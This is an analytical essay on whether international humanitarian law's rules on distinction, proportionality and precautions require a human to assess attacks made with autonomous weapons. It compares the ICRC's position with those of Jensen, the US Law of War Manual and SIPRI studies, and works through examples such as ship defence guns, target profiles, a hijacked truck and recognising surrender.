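# Do the rules of war presuppose human judgement? Recognition, foresight and proportionality in autonomous weapons

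## The rules on attacks and the weapons at issue

International humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers often call the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits the effects of armed conflict for humanitarian reasons. Its rules on attacks require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, estimate beforehand the harm an attack will do to civilians, and hold back if that harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some of these weapons, such as landmines, are old, and newer ones can do far more. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether a machine may do the recognising, estimating and weighing, or whether the rules assume that a person does it.

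### The law and its sources

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the organisation most closely tied to IHL. It is a neutral and independent body, founded in 1863, whose work led to the Geneva Conventions. Those treaties give it wartime tasks such as visiting prisoners of war and bringing relief to wounded soldiers, and it describes itself as the guardian of IHL in *What is IHL?* The ICRC also takes a side in the debate over autonomous weapons, since it wants a new treaty that would ban some of them and restrict the rest. Its interpretations of existing law are influential, but states make that law and do not always interpret it the same way.

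IHL protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped taking part: civilians, the wounded and sick, and prisoners. It also limits the weapons and methods that the fighting sides may use, as the ICRC's *What is international humanitarian law?* (2022) sets out. Its rules come mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. All 196 states have joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, according to the ICRC's *The main sources of international humanitarian law* (2017). Fewer have joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that matters most for attacks, which a diplomatic conference adopted in 1977 for conflicts between states. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted it, but several military powers, including the United States, have still not joined.

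Customary law closes much of that gap. It consists of unwritten rules that come from "a general practice accepted as law", according to the ICRC's *Geneva Conventions and the law*, and it binds every party to a conflict whatever treaties that party has signed. An ICRC-commissioned study identified 161 customary rules, including counterparts to the Protocol's main rules on attacks. Custom tends to be less specific than a treaty, as the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia notes in its guide *Sources of international humanitarian law*, so debate keeps returning to the Protocol's wording. Even some who deny that the law requires a human decision-maker accept that much of this wording binds everyone. Jensen (2020), for example, treats Article 57(2), the core of the rules on precautions, as existing custom in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*.

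### The text of the rules

The ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) reprints the official text, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The inclusion of defensive acts matters here because many autonomous weapons in service are defensive.

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a person can lose protection and later regain it. Combatants also gain protection if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, which makes them *hors de combat* (out of the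 fight). Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

Article 52 sets a separate test for objects. An object is a military objective only if by its "nature, location, purpose or use" it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank normally meets the first half of the test by its nature. A hotel meets it only while troops are staying there, and a bridge may meet it because enemy forces are about to cross. Under the Protocol, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. If there is doubt whether a school, a house or a place of worship is being used for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it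 is not. Neither rule specifies how much doubt is enough.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause" incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects if this harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this test for the decision to launch an attack and for the duty to stop one. An attack can be lawful even if civilians die, and the rule gives no number, ratio or common unit for weighing the harm against the advantage. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the comparison comes before the attack. A commander who had good grounds to expect no civilian deaths does not break the rule if a bus that nobody could have foreseen drives into the blast. Launching an attack expected to kill many civilians for a trivial gain breaks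 the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

Article 57 sets out precautions, which are duties of conduct. In military operations generally, the armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians. For attacks, Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from launching an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. If it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, or that the harm will be excessive, the attack must stop. The attacker must also give civilians effective advance warning where circumstances permit and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

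The ICRC, following definitions in later weapons treaties, takes "feasible" in that article to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Queguiner, in a study of the precautionary rules, still regards them as "clear standards of conduct", and says the wording is flexible because mistakes are inevitable and military and humanitarian interests are hard to balance. For engineers, that flexibility is an obstacle. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, asks how a system is to learn which targets satisfy these principles when learning depends on "a precise labeling that almost cannot exist by design".

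### Weapons that select their own targets

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely used approach defines it by what it does. The 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, follows this approach and defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention after activation. To engage a target means to apply force to it.

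Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors take readings from the surroundings, such as heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radar emissions. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, which is a generalised description of a kind of target, for example the infrared signature and direction of travel of a type of armoured vehicle. When the readings fit the profile, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it has chosen a kind of target, an area and a period, but does not know which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

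A very simple device can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Bryan Jack, a US Army lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, traces the first mines set off by a person's presence or contact to Gabriel Rains, an American officer who buried artillery shells fitted with pressure caps in the 1840s. The cap is the sensor, and the target profile is anything that presses on it hard enough. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in engaging targets was an air-dropped torpedo from the Second World War that homed on sound.

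Most navies have close-in weapon systems, guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles, and similar systems on land protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the emissions of enemy radars. A loitering munition operates for longer and over a wider area, circling until something matches its target profile and then diving on it. Israel's Harpy NG, built to attack radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

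*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the definition covers the robots of the *Terminator* films and also anti-radiation missiles and point-defence guns. Anyone who holds that every autonomous weapon is unlawful must then condemn weapons that navies have carried for decades. The record of a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea is also a poor guide to a weapon that searches for people in a town. Some governments distrust the functional approach for a different reason. The United Kingdom argued in 2019 that looking only at "critical" functions misses the safeguards that build up over a weapon's life, from design to deployment.

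Several other technologies fall outside the definition. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if an operator chooses the target and decides to fire, even if the drone can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. Decision support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets, are also excluded because a person must approve the target before a strike.

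Writers do not always keep these categories separate. Jack's list of battlefield examples of lethal autonomous weapons includes Gospel, an Israeli system that turns large amounts of data into target recommendations and "perhaps even targeting decisions". If Gospel only recommends targets, it is a decision support system. The classification of many drones depends on how the crew used them in a particular attack. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, noted in November 2026 that public information often does not establish how far a human was involved in a given attack.

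### Present uses, and the ones that are spreading

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, all of which are military objectives by nature. Most operate only where there are no civilians or where the user has taken measures, such as barriers, to keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, because armies laid them with far fewer limits. The harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

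This picture may be out of date. The ICRC's source on supervised defensive systems is a working paper from 2015, and increasingly autonomous systems have since been used widely and in many roles in the war in Ukraine. The ICRC also describes the limits as loosening. It lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, growing autonomy in weapons generally, and a wider range of targets and situations, including the use of "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions.

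None of Jack's examples establishes that a particular strike took place without a human choosing the target. Azerbaijan used Israeli Harop loitering munitions in 2020 in a campaign that knocked out a significant share of Armenia's air defences. A UN panel alleged in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been used in Libya against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, which would mean a move from targeting radars towards targeting people. Russia has used the Lancet-3 since the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine was promised almost 4,000 HX-2 strike drones in December 2024.

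Jack concludes that states have generally been able to use such weapons without breaking the law, and that no new law is needed. He gives no count of strikes or civilian casualties to support this. Even if he is right about the past, the clearest part of that record involves use against radars, missiles and ships in places with few civilians, so it cannot be assumed to hold for other targets and surroundings.

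### The point in dispute

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that an attack with one must follow the same rules as any other attack. After more than a decade of talks in Geneva, states have not agreed on a binding treaty on these weapons, and they also disagree about what the existing rules require.

The ICRC holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement". In its view, a person must determine that an attack is lawful, and may use machines for technical tasks but may not delegate that determination to them. Jensen finds in the same articles "a particular analysis that must be completed", but no requirement that a human complete it. He adds that weapons may one day do the analysis as well as people do, or better. He quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who argued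 in 2019 that the treaties "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such" and that control is at most a useful means of carrying out the rules. In a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), Jensen argues from practice that the law does not currently require a human role because states have reached no consensus on one. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues against a wider set of objections, which condemn the weapons because they are not human.

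Suppose a loitering munition finds a radar in a field, and its software correctly determines that the radar is a military objective and that no civilian is near. No person has made that assessment, either for this radar or for the kinds of target and surroundings the weapon might meet. The munition destroys the radar and hurts nobody the law protects. On Jensen's reading, the legal requirement is met because the necessary analysis took place and was correct, but on the ICRC's reading, the person who activated the weapon failed in a legal duty.

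## What it means to say the rules presuppose human judgement, and whom they bind

Jensen and the ICRC agree that the rules on attacks bind people, not the munition. They disagree about what the person who activated it had to do first. The phrase "presuppose human judgement" obscures this because people use it for four claims that can be true or false independently.

### Four claims in one phrase

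The duty-bearer claim is that IHL binds only people and the states and armed groups they act for. States affirmed this in 2019, when the Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which they discuss these weapons in Geneva, recorded that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites that statement. A treaty or court ruling that imposed a duty on a machine would refute the claim.

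The assessment claim is that a person, not a machine, must make the legal assessment of an attack. Only a legal argument can refute this, such as one showing that a commander may rely on a machine's determination. A test in which software classified targets better than officers would not refute it, because the law can reserve a task for people even if machines do it better. For example, a country would not have to abolish jury trials if a statistical model predicted guilt more accurately than juries.

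Trials do bear on the competence claim, which is that machines cannot make the required assessments well enough. The claim may hold for some tasks and not others, since a system might reliably tell a warship from a ferry but fail to tell a surrendering soldier from one reaching for a rifle. Anyone who wants to refute it must therefore do so task by task, after deciding whether "well enough" means as well as an average soldier, as well as a careful commander, or without error.

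The meaning claim is that only a being that understands and values what is at stake can apply terms such as "excessive". Refuting it would take a convincing account of how something that values nothing could still apply such a term. A machine's high score on a test would not be enough, because defenders of the claim can reply that the machine matched the right answers without applying the concept.

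People often treat one of these claims as if it established another. One objection Heller sets out to answer is that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL because machines lack human understanding and cannot feel compassion. This objection moves from the meaning claim to the competence claim, which requires the further premise that something without understanding cannot reliably reach the right verdict. That premise is false in many fields. For example, a thermometer detects fevers better than a hand on the forehead without knowing what a fever is. The premise is more plausible for "excessive", because there is no independent measure of excess against which to check the machine.

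The assessment claim does not follow from the competence claim either. If machines are bad at recognising civilians, a commander who relies on them in a town probably fails to take feasible precautions, which the law already forbids. But this prohibition would lapse once the machines improved, whereas the assessment claim is supposed to hold however good they become. The meaning claim supports the assessment claim better. If a machine cannot apply "excessive" at all, and the law requires someone to apply it, then a person must. This argument fails if the law only forbids excessive harm and does not prescribe how an attacker avoids it.

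Tax law shows that a duty can rest on people alone while a machine does all the assessing, so the duty-bearer claim can hold where the other three fail. A company owes tax on its profits, and it may let software calculate the amount. The software may be more accurate than any accountant, and nobody thinks that calculating a profit requires appreciating what money means to people. If the return is wrong, the tax office pursues the company, not the software.

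A judge, by contrast, who signs whatever verdict a program produces has failed in the duty to decide the case, even if every verdict is correct. Moving from the duty-bearer claim to the assessment claim therefore requires a reason to think that a commander's duty is more like the judge's than the company's.

### The ICRC's argument from the addressee

The ICRC argues that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, applying IHL depends on human decisions and actions. Some rules refer to these human beings expressly, as Article 57(2) does with "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that determination. They must judge, among other things, whether an object is a military objective and whether any technical processes they rely on are good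 enough for the attack to comply with IHL.

It is true that states are abstract entities and can act only through people, but this shows only that some person must do something, not what that person must do. A state also collects taxes and inspects bridges only through people, and they leave much of the work to instruments.

Article 57(2) matters more, but its drafting history, which Jensen recounts, gives little support to either side. At the conference that adopted the Protocol, Switzerland complained that its wording was ambiguous and might burden junior personnel with a responsibility that belonged to higher ranks. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar statements. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a very large majority nevertheless wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to take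 very serious decisions about civilians. The delegates were arguing about rank, and their statements do not show that they intended to exclude machines from the assessment or considered allowing them to make it.

The drafters presumably assumed that a person would do the verifying and weighing, since there was no alternative in 1977. The rules presuppose human judgement in that sense, but the drafters' assumption does not automatically make it a legal requirement. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of this body of law and wants states to explore alternatives.

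The ICRC has a better argument available, based on how commanders already rely on other people. Jensen cites an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks a position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. The pilot does not repeat the whole review, but the members of the cell help plan the attack, so the assessment stays with people whom the law binds. Relying on software is different, because when software alone classifies the target, nobody with a legal duty has classified it. This is a reason to treat delegation to a machine more strictly than delegation to a colleague, but it does not show that the law forbids delegating to a machine.

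### The same premise in American hands

The US Department of Defense also accepts the duty-bearer claim, but uses it differently in its Law of War Manual. The Department first issued the Manual in June 2015 and describes it in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* as authoritative legal guidance for its personnel. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre quotes the Manual's position that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and not on weapons, since an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. The law therefore "does not require weapons to make legal determinations", even if a weapon can make factual ones, such as whether to fire or which target to select.

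This answers critics who object that a weapon cannot obey the principle of distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives much the same reply, that these critics misunderstand the principle, which binds combatants. The reply works only against that form of the objection, because a weapon's limitations still determine what its user may lawfully do with it. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from farmers where both are present launches an indiscriminate attack.

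Scharre's conclusion is close to the ICRC's. The person who launches the weapon may delegate particular targeting functions to it, but not the decision to attack or the judgement that the attack is lawful. That person therefore needs enough information about the targets, the weapon, the surroundings and the context. The weapon's freedom of action must also be limited in time, space, targets and means, because a judgement made at launch can go out of date. Scharre does not think a person must approve every target, since a single attack can include many engagements.

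His ban on delegation has the same gap as the ICRC's, because someone can be answerable for the lawfulness of an attack without having to judge it personally. His demand for information is easier to defend, since someone with a duty to ensure that an attack is lawful needs some basis for believing that it will be.

The Manual's distinction between legal and factual determinations is also hard to apply. It classes target selection as factual, while the ICRC insists on human judgement about whether an object is a military objective. The two positions are compatible when the target is an incoming anti-ship missile, because a person can decide in advance that all such missiles are military objectives, and the weapon need only identify one. But when the target is a hotel where troops are staying, the legal question arises again whenever the troops might have left. A weapon that selects hotels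 to strike is therefore making more than a factual determination.

### The case that no human need make the assessment

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report against "killer robots". Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, opened his reply with an old saying that a sword is never a killer but a tool in the killer's hands. Schmitt argued, both alone and in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher), that the legal question is whether an attack complies with the rules, which do not separately require a human decision at the moment of the strike. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of IHL, likewise holds both the duty-bearer claim and the view that compliance is what counts.

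Jensen makes the most detailed case against requiring a human assessor. He accepts that people have duties, and he reads "those who plan or decide" as covering every level of command, in particular anyone who orders an autonomous weapon into battle. But he denies that these people must carry out the analysis themselves.

Jensen is right that states lack consensus. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes "sharply divergent views" at the Geneva session that ended on 6 March 2026, where several states wanted binding language on human judgement and control. This disagreement only weakly supports Jensen's conclusion that the law does not require human judgement. States have not agreed on a new rule, but an existing treaty can impose a duty even while its parties argue about what it means. If disagreement were enough to defeat a requirement of human assessment, it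 would also defeat the claim that states have accepted assessment by machines. Jensen must also assume that whatever the law does not clearly forbid is allowed. That assumption suits the question of whether a type of weapon is banned better than it suits Article 57, because planners already have duties under that article and the dispute is over how they can fulfil them.

His other main argument concerns the purpose of the law. In *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a post on the ICRC's blog, he asks whether IHL is meant to give victims of war the "best protections possible" or only the best that humans can provide. He imagines a weapon that uses sensors spread across an area to tell a hostile fighter from a civilian in a crowd more reliably than a person can. If fewer civilians die, he argues, it does not matter that no human applied the principle of distinction. He also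 insists that no such weapon may enter service until thorough testing proves it applies the law correctly.

If a weapon like that existed, refusing to use it would be hard to justify to the civilians it could have spared. But the example is hypothetical, and although it supports using the machine's analysis, it does not show that commanders may skip their own. It also works better for distinction than for proportionality. On this view, as Jensen describes it, the best application of proportionality is the one that causes the least civilian harm while still accomplishing the mission. Under Article 51(5)(b), however, an attack that accomplishes its mission with the least harm any method allows can still be unlawful, because the mission was not worth that much harm. A person or a machine has to weigh the mission against the harm, and a low casualty count does not prove that this was done.

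The standard by which lawyers review attacks gives another reason to keep a person involved. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* argues that because the rules leave assessments to the discretion of a reasonable military commander, the decision cycle must include a human assessment that can be called reasonable. The article leaves open where in the cycle this assessment must occur. A commander's judgement when launching the weapon could qualify, and on a looser view, a judgement made during design might too.

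### Duties of result and duties of conduct

Whether a correct strike satisfies a rule depends on the kind of duty the rule imposes. A duty of result requires a person to bring about a certain outcome, by whatever method, as when a courier guarantees delivery by Friday. A duty of conduct requires the person to act in a certain way, whatever happens afterwards. For example, a surgeon owes the patient careful treatment but does not guarantee a cure.

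Some rules on attacks are duties of conduct, not result, so the harmless destruction of the radar does not by itself settle the matter in Jensen's favour. The ban on attacking civilians comes nearest to a duty of result, though even that ban concerns whom an attacker targets and not simply who gets hurt. Proportionality depends on expected harm, so a lucky outcome does not excuse a reckless attack. The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target is plainly one of conduct, and a commander can breach it without hurting anyone.

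Even so, the assessment claim does not follow. People often fulfil duties of conduct through instruments. A ship's officer, for example, keeps a lookout partly by radar. Jensen can say that a commander who sends a well-tested machine to verify a target has verified it. To answer him, the ICRC must show that the required conduct includes an act of judgement by a person.

The case that the rules presuppose human judgement is stronger for some duties than for others. Verification is largely a matter of establishing facts, which instruments often do well. The duty to refrain from launching an attack expected to cause excessive harm applies to the decision to launch, and with an autonomous weapon a human planner makes that decision before the machine has detected anything to assess. The machine's later calculations cannot inform that decision, so the planner needs at least an estimate of the harm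 the whole mission might cause and a view of whether the likely gain justifies it. Software could supply the estimate, but it is hard to see how a planner who did not consider it could comply except by luck.

### What lawyers agree on

In a SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) trace much of the dispute to two views of international humanitarian law (IHL). On the first view, IHL is purely "effects-based", and armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected or actual effects are lawful. On the second, IHL also requires people to make evaluations and judgements. The study found no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement compliance requires.

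It did find an intermediate position in the Geneva debate, which holds that only people are responsible for carrying out the law's demands, but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when that makes unlawful harm less likely. This position accepts the duty-bearer claim but not a strict assessment claim. The principle on responsibility that states adopted in 2019 does not settle which position is right. It requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that responsibility differs from agency, the actual exercise of judgement.

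States and experts disagree about which people the rules bind in practice. An autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on the engineers who designed its target profile, the staff who chose the area and the commander who activated it. Some place responsibility on a single commander, as the person best able to judge the context. Others spread it across the chain of command. Critics of the second approach fear that nobody will be fully responsible. Its defenders reply that modern armed forces already work this way, and that this is acceptable if it is clear who decides what. The choice also affects the claim that the rules require a human assessment of an attack. If an engineer's decision years earlier counts as part of that assessment, almost any weapon can meet the requirement, which then demands little judgement about the attack itself.

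For the later study, SIPRI brought 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and universities to Stockholm in November 2022. All supported the view that autonomous weapons may add to human decision-making on the use of force but not replace it. Bruun and colleagues also conclude that states seem to agree that nothing in existing treaties or custom prevents people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the assessments the law requires, and that such reliance has limits. The experts' agreement is useful evidence of professional opinion, but the meeting was small and held in English, and some smaller governments could not send a legal adviser.

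Participants gave four reasons for limiting reliance, which do not all support the same claim. The first two were that some rules are addressed to people, for which they cited Article 57(2)(a) most often, and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. As one participant put it, "the law does not bite on machines". Both reasons support the duty-bearer claim. The third was that some rules require judgements of context and value that no technical indicator can capture, which combines the competence and meaning claims. The fourth was ethical and relied on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about what that clause implies for these weapons.

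Accountability gives the assessment claim some indirect support. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, only natural persons can be guilty of war crimes, and guilt normally requires knowledge and intent. If software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the commander may have had neither, although the state can still be responsible for what its forces do. Requiring a person to assess the attack would make it easier to identify someone who knew what was likely to happen. But honest human mistakes can also leave nobody criminally liable.

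The United States and the United Kingdom were among the states that saw fewer legal limits. In their view, the rules allow heavy reliance on machines if decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. They also held that a person can exercise judgement well before the weapon engages a target. Some participants thought that the present limits come from the technology, not the law. If so, the limits will recede as machines improve, whereas legal limits would remain. Yet Boulanin and colleagues found that even these opposing camps expect the user to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects.

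### A gun that fires faster than its crew can react

A close-in weapon system such as the American Phalanx is a difficult case for both sides. Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile three kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. It will hit in ten seconds. The captain has already switched the gun to automatic, and it fires before anyone on board has identified the object.

Using a ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles would be unlawful if a person had to assess each target, but the ICRC does not require that. It treats the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated and requires the user to assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make. A captain on the open sea can do this because the gun responds only to fast objects closing on the ship, an incoming missile is a military objective by nature, and the crew can check that no civilian aircraft or vessels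 are near.

This makes the gun lawful but weakens the assessment claim. The captain has judged a kind of target, a stretch of sea and a period of time, without judging any particular object. If that counts as context-specific human judgement, other autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful merely because no human decides on the individual target. The ICRC has to argue that users of those weapons cannot foresee the possible strikes well enough, which depends partly on how predictable the weapons are.

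The gun example does not prove Jensen's view either. The captain might instead activate the gun in a narrow strait under a busy air route, without checking the air traffic or finding out whether the gun can recognise an airliner. If the gun then destroys an incoming missile and nobody is hurt, there has been no violation on a purely effects-based reading, even though the captain skipped a check that would have taken a minute. Jensen could say that the required analysis took place if the software was able to exclude airliners. But the captain did not know that it could, and luck can hardly satisfy a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

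Suppose instead that the captain knows of extensive tests in similar traffic, in which the gun never selected an airliner, and relies on them without checking the sky. This captain has made a judgement about the machine, and on Jensen's reading that can be enough. The ICRC would also want the captain to judge whether the strikes the gun might make in that strait, on that day, would be lawful. The wording of Article 57 supports the ICRC's view here, because the captain had time to look and might have seen something the tests did not cover, such as a damaged airliner descending towards the ship. The wording would support that view much less if a check could add nothing to what the gun's own sensors detect.

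## Recognising who and what may be attacked

A ship's gun can rely on a few measurements because few civilian objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile does. On land, soldiers, civilians and their vehicles can look alike, and the law protects some of them only at certain times.

### What an attacker has to recognise

An attacker must first tell combatants from civilians. In a war between uniformed armies, clothing is enough to do this in most cases. Where fighters wear ordinary clothes, the attacker has to go by conduct, because civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing at troops obviously counts as direct participation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists other acts that can count but are hard to see, such as keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and laying improvised bombs.

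A uniformed soldier may also be *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and so protected from attack. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, applies the term to soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded, anyone in the enemy's power, and anyone defenceless through unconsciousness, shipwreck or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances "should" recognise, as *hors de combat*, so an attacker cannot avoid the rule by not looking.

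An object can be a military objective by nature, location, purpose or use. In *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, Wagner (2012) gives weapons, depots and command posts as examples of objectives by nature, and mountain passes and river crossings as examples of objectives by location. Sensors are best suited to objectives by nature, since a tank can be recognised by its shape and heat wherever it is. They are less suited to objectives by location or purpose, because a pass looks the same whether or not an army needs it, and purpose depends on the enemy's plans.

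### How a sensor reading becomes a match

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) suggests that a weapon could pick out enemy soldiers simply by looking for any heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

To build such a weapon, designers first replace the legal category "combatant" with things a sensor can measure, here body heat and an object that reflects radar as a gun does. In the field, an infrared camera records a warm patch and a radar records an echo. Software estimates the size of the patch, compares the echo with stored examples and measures the distance between the patch and the source of the echo. Such comparisons usually produce scores, not a yes or no. If the scores pass a threshold that people set beforehand, they count as a match and the weapon strikes.

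According to the ICRC, performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a target, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile requires, how reliable the software is and how accurately the strike lands. Better engineering can improve the last three, but it cannot correct a profile that fits the law badly. Even with perfect sensors and software, Sparrow's profile would match a farmer out hunting, a soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet and a wounded soldier lying beside his rifle. Wagner makes a similar point about people who carry rifles for hunting or for their own safety. He calls profile matching mechanical and quantitative. He expected it to become accurate enough for some kinds of object but to remain far more problematic for individuals.

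Setting the threshold also involves a legal choice, because the Protocol's rule on doubt does not specify how much doubt is needed for it to apply. An engineer who allows the weapon to fire at a score of 0.9 fixes that amount for every later encounter, whatever the surroundings.

A weapon can match a target correctly without establishing the target's legal status. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies the traditional account of knowledge, on which someone knows something only if they believe it, it is true and they have good grounds for believing it. Suppose a soldier correctly concludes that a man is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The soldier is right only by luck, since the charity also treats fighters. A weapon can also be right by luck, for example when it strikes an armed man who happens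 to be an enemy soldier in a district where most armed men are farmers.

Anyone who relies on the match therefore needs reason to think that anything fitting the profile in that place is a lawful target. Sometimes they have it. For example, the ICRC accepts that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to respond to the sonar signature and other features of a type of enemy submarine.

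### The thief, the rifle and the truck

The ICRC gives three examples in which a weapon's sensors might give much the same readings in cases that the law treats differently. In the first, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for profit, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and may be attacked while he does so.

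No image of the theft shows the motive, so a soldier watching through a camera could not recognise it either. But a soldier on the spot might challenge the thief, follow him or arrest him. If the doubt remains, the thief counts as a civilian. A weapon that never fired at people carrying crates would comply with that rule without understanding motive, but it would let some of the enemy's helpers go.

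*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* recommends much the same caution wherever fighters and civilians look alike. The attacker should hold fire until someone commits a hostile act, such as pointing a weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects. The article treats recognising these acts as a task for object recognition, which works better when the weapon is pointed at friendly troops than when it is pointed at protected people. For example, a shopkeeper who points a gun at a looter is threatening a civilian but taking no part in the war.

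In the second example, a soldier lays down his rifle and raises his hands, but a system might register his movements as much like those of a soldier shouldering a rifle to fire. This is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because the two men move differently, a camera can record the difference, and a system could in principle learn it. Only trials can establish whether it would tell them apart through smoke, at a distance and from an awkward angle.

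The third is a civilian truck that an army takes over to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while that use lasts, perhaps an hour. Software may identify the model of truck perfectly during that hour and also afterwards, when the truck is carrying a family away from the fighting. Designers could add an indicator of military use, such as armed men in the back, but a tarpaulin would hide them from software and human observers alike. A human who had watched the truck leave a barracks would still have reason to think it was carrying troops.

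The ICRC concludes that a treaty should limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature and ban those designed or used to target people. Its truck example supports the first proposal well, because a tank or radar, unlike a truck, seldom changes legal status from hour to hour. (Changes in circumstances after activation are a question of foresight.) The case for banning anti-personnel weapons depends more on the rules protecting people who surrender or are wounded.

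### Surrender

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that machines can tell military from civilian objects very accurately, at least in some settings, but argues that they would still struggle to recognise surrender. It is harder to see what soldiers are doing than to see that they are soldiers, and signals of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit. Even the white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

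For Sparrow, recognising surrender therefore means recognising an intention to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. Some soldiers feign surrender, which is a form of perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections to gain an advantage. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, enemy troops could raise them whenever it approached and resume fighting once it had left, but if it discounted such signals, it would kill people who meant them. Sparrow thinks a sophisticated enough machine could solve these problems, but he expected them to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Part of that forecast is out of date because he based it on the computer vision of 2015, though telling real from feigned surrender depends less on better cameras.

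*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that recognising surrender does not require inferring the enemy's state of mind, because Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. The person surrendering must make that intention clear, and there are established ways to do so, such as laying down arms and raising hands. These gestures usually also leave the person unable to fight. The paper adds that machines can recognise such patterns reliably and that some weapons already do.

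This is a good answer to the claim that recognising a surrender always requires mind-reading, but it leaves open who the gesture must be clear to. Raised hands may be obvious to anyone standing nearby but invisible to a cheap sensor. According to the article, an attacker's duty depends on the information reasonably available, a principle from a post-war American trial of German generals. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear who is badly wounded, but the pilot of a fast jet attacking the same trench cannot, and does not break the law by failing to notice.

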